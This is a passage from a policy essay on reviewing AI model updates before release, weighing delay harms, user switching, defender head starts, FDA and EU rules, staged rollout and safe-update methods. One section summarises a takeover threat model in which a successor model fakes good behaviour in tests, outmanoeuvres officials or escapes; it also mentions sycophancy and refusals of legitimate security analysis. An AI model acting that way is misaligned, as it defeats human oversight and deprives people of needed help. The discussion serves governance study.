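A developer has commercial reasons to call an update safer, because the claim reassures customers and regulators and makes any delay look harmful. The developer also chooses most of the tests, and may prefer measures that favour the versions people use most. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This does not prove that OpenAI misreported its results, and the company had released a safer model that some customers disliked.

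Outside testers have interests too. CCDH campaigns for regulation, and Newsroom America reports that the group behind the 2026 test is assisting Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Child safety groups may also focus on a product's worst failures, since their job is to find them. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. Independence from the developer is valuable, but a reviewer still needs to see the prompts and the scoring.

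The most useful evidence would come from an outside team that compares the exact product people will use with its predecessor, including the predecessor's current stopgaps. The team should keep some prompts secret so that engineers cannot train the update to pass them, and should also ask about subjects unrelated to the repair. Graders should score the severity of any failures without knowing which version wrote each answer. If the update is a stronger model, the team needs to test its dangerous capabilities separately.

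Publishing the paired answers, the number of prompts, and the margin of error would let others check the result. The developer should also let the team examine a sample of real conversations, with privacy protections, to see whether the improvement holds in ordinary use.

The reviewer should also see the notes of the developer's testers, including those who disagreed with the decision to release. In April 2025, an outside reviewer would have learned little about sycophancy from OpenAI's favourable test scores, but a few sentences from the testers who thought the model felt off could have led the reviewer to test for it.

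## What else happens while the public version is held back

A review can affect more than the people who stay on the previous version. Some users may switch to another company's product, security teams may lack a tool that would help them stop attackers, and the developer may keep using the new model in its own research. These effects should be counted only if the delay causes them. For instance, any harm from the developer's internal use should be left out if the developer would have used the model that way without the review.

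### The gap between internal and public models

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that withholding a finished model from the public can make AI more dangerous if the developer keeps using it. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later.

The essay is mainly about the risk that an AI system, or a few people who control one, could take over the world. Suppose a company uses one model to do AI research, and that model builds a much stronger successor. Only the successor is capable of a takeover, but its goals depend on the model that built it. A reviewer who waits to examine the successor may be too late, because it might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre officials trying to stop it, or escape. The most dangerous stage is therefore the internal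 research, which a check before public release does not cover.

If a long wait leaves public models months behind, officials and voters can't see how fast AI is advancing or prepare for it. A few people inside one company have abilities nobody else has, and outside researchers can't use the best model to study safety. Giving selected outsiders access would help, but the author guesses it would miss most of the benefits of a public release.

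The essay also argues against its own view. Delay probably reduces misuse by criminals in the short term. Its longer-term effect is unclear, because people also learn about the risks from a public release and more of them can build defences. Faster AI research may be the biggest drawback of releasing early. Rival developers can use a public model to automate their research, or train their own models on its answers, which brings powerful AI closer and narrows the leading developer's advantage. Developers could block such requests, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

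The author tentatively concludes that the benefits of release are larger, and that nobody should delay a public release without also slowing development and internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic partly met that condition in 2026, when OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and Anthropic postponed pretraining.

The argument hardly applies to a simple fix, because a fixed chatbot is no better at AI research than the version it replaces. For a much stronger model, the wider gap should be counted as a harm of delay. But unless AI research is moving extremely fast, a review of two to four weeks widens the gap much less than the months Mythos spent inside Anthropic.

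The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the essay's point about internal use. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, OpenAI's investigation identified the main cause as a research model that the company used only internally. A review before public release would not have covered that model. But the break-in is not a harm of delay, since nothing suggests that a review was keeping the model from the public.

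### Submitting a worse version sooner

A mandatory wait may also change what developers submit. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, imagines two companies racing to release first because the winner gets a larger share of the market. Their models become safer the longer they work on them. If a regulator makes each company wait for a fixed period after submitting its model, both submit earlier by the length of that wait. With a four-week wait, a company that would have released in week 20 submits in week 16. The public gets the model on the same day, but with four weeks less work in it. The review then causes no delay harm, but it raises the new version's harm rate for as long as people use that version.

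This result assumes that the company can't change the AI model during the review and that the wait reveals no flaws. Neither assumption was true of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI improved after SecureBio reported a problem. Carpenter and Ezell note that a review also gives companies a reason to test more. Qi's model is a good argument against a waiting period without tests, but a weak one against review.

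### Whether users moved in the summer of 2026

Users who leave during a wait may choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards a skilled user can remove. In the invented example, people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, and each day of waiting leads to 100 extra serious harms. Suppose 3% of those uses move to a model that causes 6 harms per million uses, compared with 1 for the new version. Each day of waiting then leads to 112 extra harms. If those users never return, there are still 15 extra harms a day after the release. Over 200 days that adds 3,000 harms, as many as the original 30-day wait.

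The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June is the best test of whether people leave. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable in the three days before the suspension. Hua used labels on their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) to identify which Claude model had helped.

| Period | Labelled pull requests that named Fable 5 |
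|---|---|
| Three days before the suspension | 82.3% |
| During the suspension | 0.9% |
| 2–15 July, after access returned | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of labelled pull requests named Opus 4.8, an older model from the same company. That figure would leave out developers who stopped using Anthropic's models entirely. Developers overall kept working, each opening about 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, labelled or not, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release.

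The suspension may not have harmed these developers much, either. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% interval: −1.4 to 4.3). Acceptance is a crude measure, though, because projects accepted more than 90% of these developers' pull requests anyway, and in a sample that Hua checked, the developers had approved 95% themselves.

Fortune (2026) reports that even after Fable returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens, or pieces of text, that businesses bought from Anthropic. An estimate of the harm from delay would therefore be far too high if it assumed that every Claude customer was waiting for Fable.

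*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, blames the suspension for a shift to Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
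| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Z.ai and four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Z.ai released a cheap new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the suspension, so it would probably have gained users even without the suspension. The five Chinese companies together lost a little share, so Z.ai may have taken most of its gains from the other four. Companies outside the table gained almost five points, and some of them may also be Chinese. Anthropic's total traffic was still about a fifth higher in late June than in the week before Fable's launch.

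The move to Chinese models also began too early for the delays to explain it. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models led American ones for a 20th straight week in mid-September, so the lead began around the start of May, about six weeks before the suspension. Chinese models still led in late November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

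Price is a better explanation for the summer's surge in Chinese models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, lists a million output tokens at $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* also links the surge to cost-cutting. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, finds that use of closed models kept growing in the 18 months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, so the cheaper models did not simply replace the expensive ones.

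These figures show a trend towards cheaper models and at most a small response to the delays. Delaying a repair would probably drive away even fewer people, because users would not lose something they already had, as Fable's users did. Without better evidence, a reviewer should add little or nothing to the count of harms for users who leave.

### A head start for defenders

A model that is good at hacking can also help people find and fix security flaws, so the count should include attacks that defenders prevent, or fail to prevent, because its release is delayed. Developers can make the delay useful by giving defenders the model first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws before the public release.

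*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long such a head start should last. In its model, a defender and an attacker race over one to three security flaws, each taking one step a week. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which customers then take nine weeks to install. The attacker must either find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it) or work backwards from the patch.

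Each step has a weekly chance of success, which rises with better AI. Nobody has measured these chances, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from test results. Moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview raises the chance of writing an exploit from 14% to 26%, and of writing a patch from 24% to 31%. A step with a 25% weekly chance takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps, and ignoring the attacker's option of working backwards from the patch, gives these averages:

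| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone speeds up the attacker more than the defender. The defender gains an advantage only by having the model first. An ordinary review, in which neither side has it, postpones the attacker's gain but gives the defender no head start.

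The company in the model weighs the damage from attacks against a cost for each week it withholds its AI from attackers. With two flaws, its best choice is a 24-week head start, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be with an immediate public release. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated probabilities in a one-flaw version of the model, some head start was best in 80–95% of trials.

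The best length for the head start is much less certain than its benefit. It falls to 12 weeks with one flaw, and it depends on how much the researchers assumed the company gives up by waiting. They set this at 5% of the damage that an attacker can do in a week through a completely unpatched flaw. That figure leaves out people harmed by a flawed predecessor, and including them would shorten the best head start. The researchers also assumed that attackers can't get an equally good AI model elsewhere in the meantime.

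### When attackers can get a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* drops this last assumption. It examines whether a company should let anyone download a model and compares four policies: keeping control of access, giving defenders a head start before publication, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with almost none.

Skilled attackers might steal the model, train a copy on its answers or use a foreign rival. In the paper's example, they take 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it would therefore help the defenders more than these attackers. But casual criminals, who have little chance of finding a substitute, would gain almost the full benefit of publication.

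A head start works only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the model becomes public. The chance of that is

m ÷ (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × t))

Here t is the length of the head start in years, m is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, and s is the rate at which attackers find substitutes. With the example's values of m = 2.5 and s = 0.95 per year, a 30-day head start succeeds 18% of the time and a 168-day one 58%. Even a much longer head start succeeds at most 72% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute before defenders deploy protection.

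With these values, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards. The paper does not recommend that length, which is close to the two-year maximum it allows. It also tries 2,048 other combinations of values. Publishing at once with safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%.

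These percentages depend on the ranges the author chose, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Controlled access is best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones. The result also depends heavily on the amount of casual misuse, with controlled access best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. The benefits of wider access matter at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes.

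The two models differ most in their assumptions about what attackers can get elsewhere, and the evidence on that favours a short head start. If open models are only four to seven months behind, as the British institute estimates, a 168-day head start (five and a half months) could end about when attackers can download something comparable. Axios reports that two other evaluations found that Chinese systems had already caught up.

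Early access is also useful only if the model doesn't refuse the task. After the July break-in, Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

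## Rules that let safety fixes through without giving up review

A reviewer who can only release an update or hold it back must risk either release harm or delay harm. Regulators and companies have found several other options for repairs. They can do part of the review before the repair exists, finish the review after release, or change which version people use during the review.

### Approving a change before it exists

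American rules for medical devices are designed for products that stay largely the same after they go on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a maker that wants to change a device usually has to make a new submission to the FDA. This works less well for software that its maker keeps retraining. Since December 2022, the law has let makers ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device itself, in a "predetermined change control plan".

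For AI devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan in which the maker describes each intended change, explains how it will make and test the change and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker does not have to go back to the agency before releasing a listed change that passes. If a change fails for a reason the maker cannot resolve, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. Departing from the plan can lead to a court order or the seizure of the product.

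A plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes, and they must keep the device within its intended use. The maker should test each modified version against both the previous version and the original. For a chatbot, comparison with the original would reveal the gradual decline over many updates described earlier.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has used a plan for a real update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets, and the maker checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for any subgroup of patients.

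A chatbot company could have a similar plan for retraining its model to reinforce users' delusions less often. The reviewer might require that these failures fall by a stated amount, that medical advice gets no worse and that hacking ability does not rise. Most of the review would happen before anyone needs the repair, so delay would cause harm only during the final tests.

The drawback is that the company evaluates its own changes. The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes made under a plan when it reviews the maker's next application. Its guidance also lets a maker repeat a failed test if the failure turns out to be unrelated to the plan. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, ten attempts raise the chance of passing at least once to about 40%, so a plan for chatbots should limit the number of attempts.

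Urgent repairs may not qualify for a change control plan. *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (Paulsen, Drzewiecki and Ryans, 2024), a presentation of a draft policy for all devices, lists changes "to address a recall or safety issue" among those that generally do not belong in a plan. The FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the same event, gives the example of stiffening the ends of a surgical suture in response to a recall. This makes some sense, because a maker cannot describe the fix for a fault that nobody has found. But a chatbot company already knows of several kinds of failure that it will have to keep reducing, and a plan could cover those.

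Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 among 168 devices in 2024 (16.7%). If both counts are right, there were only 15 plans in 2023 and 2025 combined, so the researchers may have counted differently. Dabek's team thinks makers may be missing an opportunity, but did not identify what deters them.

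The EU AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk AI systems, which normally need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider defined the change at the first assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so the exception may not cover a model that engineers retrain and release as a new fixed version. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A company could therefore describe its future changes so broadly that almost any change fits.

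### Exempting patches

The FDA is more lenient with cybersecurity patches, most of which need no new clearance. The maker tests the patch and judges whether it does anything besides close the security hole. This avoids the delay of an official review, which matters most when attackers already know about the hole. It also tempts makers to slip other changes into a patch.

Engineers can usually point to the lines of code that an ordinary software patch changes. Retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour almost anywhere, so nobody can confirm by inspection that a retrained model differs only in the intended way. An exemption for AI would therefore work better for changes outside the model, such as new standing instructions, a stricter classifier or a rule that sends some conversations to a different model. Engineers can inspect these changes and undo them quickly. They can still do harm,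 such as when a classifier blocks people who are asking for help, so the company should have to report each change and how refusals changed afterwards.

### Releasing first and reporting later

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, lets a company send the AI Office its safety report up to 15 business days late if the office believes the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risks from AI.

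This saves less time than it seems to, because only the delivery of the report can wait. The company still has to finish the testing before release, and the testing accounts for most of the delay.

A regulator could extend the idea to plain repairs by letting a company release them after an interim report and quick regression tests, then complete the assessment within 15 business days. In the invented chatbot example, each day of waiting leads to 100 serious harms, so releasing the repair about three weeks sooner would prevent about 2,100.

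Some companies would probably never finish the assessment, much as drug companies have left many promised follow-up studies undone. Forcing a late company to withdraw the fix would punish its users, who would go back to the more harmful version. A fine, or losing the right to use the faster route next time, would penalize the company instead.

### Repairing the old model while the new one waits

When a new model is better behaved and more capable, the company could also apply the behavior fix to the old model. Distressed users would then benefit from the fix while reviewers examined the new model's hacking ability.

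In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider a similar question about companies that an outside reviewer finds breaking their own safety rules. Such a company could face no delay, or it could have to delay certain actions until it complies either in key areas or in every area. Even their most comprehensive proposal requires compliance only in key areas before those actions can go ahead. By the same logic, a reviewer worried about hacking could hold back the stronger model without delaying the distress repair.

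The company may reply that it cannot separate the two. Sometimes that will be true, and sometimes the company will want customers to move to the new model. A reviewer will find it hard to tell which, because separating them is difficult. The old model may not learn the same behaviour from the same training examples, and engineers have to train and test two models instead of one. Retraining can also damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that further training can quickly erode a model's safeguards even when the people doing it mean no harm.

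Their own method puts a mathematical limit on such damage. They call a way of updating a model safe if, for every possible set of new training data D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

Here θ stands for the numbers that make up the model, and M(θ, D′) for the change that training on D′ makes to them. The score φ measures failure on a question x with correct answer y, and E is the average over the kinds of question the model already handles. After any update, the average failure must not exceed the chosen limit δ.

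To guarantee this, the researchers first compute a region around the model's current numbers in which every setting meets the limit. Engineers can then train the model however they like. If the result falls outside the region, they move it to the nearest point inside. Finding the largest such region exactly is impractical, so the researchers approximate it with simple shapes, such as a box with one dimension per number. On tasks that included recognising handwritten digits, classifying hate speech and adapting a model to several languages, the method preserved earlier performance at least as well as the usual techniques, which offer no guarantee.

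Suppose engineers repairing the chatbot set a limit of 1% on wrong answers to medical questions, and the old model gets 0.8% wrong. The repair could add two wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If people ask a million of these questions a day, that is 2,000 more wrong answers a day, all within the guarantee. A limit on the average also does not stop failures from becoming more severe, unless the score takes severity into account. Because engineers estimate the average from a sample of questions, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong.

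The method protects only properties that someone has thought to measure. It would not have prevented the sycophancy of April 2025, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured. It also cannot certify a property that the old model already fails. Nor does it guarantee that the repair will work, since, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out, an update that changes nothing meets their definition. If engineers set limits on several properties, the update has to stay inside all the regions, which may leave too little room for the repair. A reviewer could reasonably accept such a guarantee in place of some regression tests, but would still have to test whether the flaw has shrunk and look for problems that the limits do not cover.

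### Restricting the predecessor

A company can also reduce the harm of waiting by limiting what the old version does. OpenAI did this in 2025 by sending sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimates that messages showing any of the three problems its October update addressed make up at most 0.09% of the total. Even with false alarms, the vast majority of users could use the old version as before.

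Suppose the chatbot's detector catches conversations that account for 60% of the old version's 200 serious harms a day, and the safer model halves the harm in those conversations. The old version then causes 140 harms a day. The new version would cause 100, so each day of delay causes 40 extra harms instead of 100. A review that was worth a delay of at most 30 days is now worth one of up to 75.

The company could even send these conversations to the version under review. The people who most need the fix would get it first, but they would also be the first exposed to any faults the reviewer had not yet found. Clinicians should check at least a sample of that version's answers before the company tries this.

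A regulator would do better to require a restriction based on the old version's measured failures than on the company's description of an update as safer. A rule based on that description would penalise honesty, because a company could avoid the restriction by calling the update a general improvement. The reviewer should also ask how much harm the restriction has prevented, because a company might adopt one that looks good but protects few people, like the instructions to 737 MAX pilots.

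### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the company gives the update to a small group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The ordinary flaw in the earlier example raises the new version's harm rate to 11 per million uses, compared with 2 for its predecessor. By the earlier formula, the company needs about 1.3 million uses of each version to detect the difference. If 1% of the chatbot's 100 million daily uses go to the update, this test takes little more than a day, and the flaw causes about 13 extra harms. Releasing the update to everyone and rolling it back after four days would cause 4,000 extra harms. These estimates assume that somebody recognises each harm as it happens.

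But a staged release still delays the fix for everyone outside the group. If the fix is good, giving it to 1% of users leaves 99 of the 100 daily harms it could prevent. Suppose the company keeps it at 1% for three days, 10% for three and 50% for four. Over those ten days, 767 preventable harms would occur, compared with 1,000 if the company withheld the fix throughout. A company that is serious about a safety fix therefore has to widen access quickly once the early results look good.

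The first group must also include enough of the people the flaw would harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the old version answers 1% of these people badly and the new one 2%. The company then needs to check about 2,400 people on each version. With 700 million weekly users, the time this takes depends on the size of the first group:

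| Share of users given the update | People with possible signs each week | Time to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 490 | About 5 weeks |
| 1% | 4,900 | 3–4 days |
| 10% | 49,000 | About 8 hours |

The first row is optimistic, since many of the same people would return each week. Choosing the group at random prevents a company from seeking a favorable result by starting with business customers, few of whom would bring up delusions while using the AI for work.

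The reviewer should see the company's monitoring data during each stage, because official incident reports would arrive too late. The EU code gives a company 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health, from when it learns that its model was involved. Incident reports also miss some problems. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in a medical AI model's performance, because that is not a reportable event.

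Staged release limits how many people a flaw harms before the company stops it, but this doesn't help if a single misuse could be catastrophic. If one user in ten million would use the model for a devastating attack, a release to a random 1% of 700 million users has about a 50% chance of reaching such a person, and the company might learn of the danger only from the attack. Starting with vetted organisations, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, is safer for this kind of risk.

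A model published for download cannot have a staged release in this sense, because the first people to receive it can pass copies on. The developer could run the model on its own computers for a few weeks before publishing it. That would expose many ordinary flaws, but not what people might do with the model after removing its safeguards.

### A one-page record for the reviewer

A reviewer could combine these designs in a short record, opened when the review begins. The proposed record below is filled in for the invented chatbot, at a point when the company has already started sending risky conversations to a safer model.

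| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Predecessor's harm rate | 1.4 per million uses (2 before the restriction) |
| New version's harm rate | 1 per million uses, plausibly 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Uses per day | 100 million |
| Delay harm | 40 a day, plausibly 10 to 60 |
| Expected length of review | 10 days |
| What the review could find | False reassurance about symptoms: 2% chance that the flaw exists, 45% chance of finding it, 300,000 harms avoided if found |
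| Expected result | 2,700 harms prevented, 400 caused by delay |
| Date for a stronger restriction | Day 10, if there is no decision |

On the first day, the company should apply a restriction that inconveniences few people. The date in the last row is for a stronger restriction that would inconvenience more people, such as replacing the chatbot's answers in any conversation that shows signs of delusion with a reply written by clinicians. The reviewer and the company should agree on that date at the start, before either has a reason to argue for an exception.

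This date differs from the FDA's deadlines, which seem to have led officials to approve some drugs too hastily. If the reviewer misses it, the update stays unapproved and testing continues, but the old version is restricted so that it does less harm in the meantime. The company may still press for quick approval to avoid the restriction, so the reviewer should publish the reasons for any decision made in the last few days before the date.

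Most of the figures will come from the company, which benefits if the new version looks much safer than the old one. The record partly discourages exaggeration, because a company that overstates the old version's harm rate to hurry the reviewer also strengthens the case for restricting a product it is still selling. Overstating the new version's safety has no such drawback, so the reviewer should check the new version's safety figures first.

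After the decision, the reviewer should add to the record the flaws that the review found, since recall databases leave these out. Months later, the reviewer should add the flaws that the review missed. After a few dozen reviews, later reviewers would have some evidence of how likely an update is to have a serious flaw and how likely a review is to find it, instead of having to guess.
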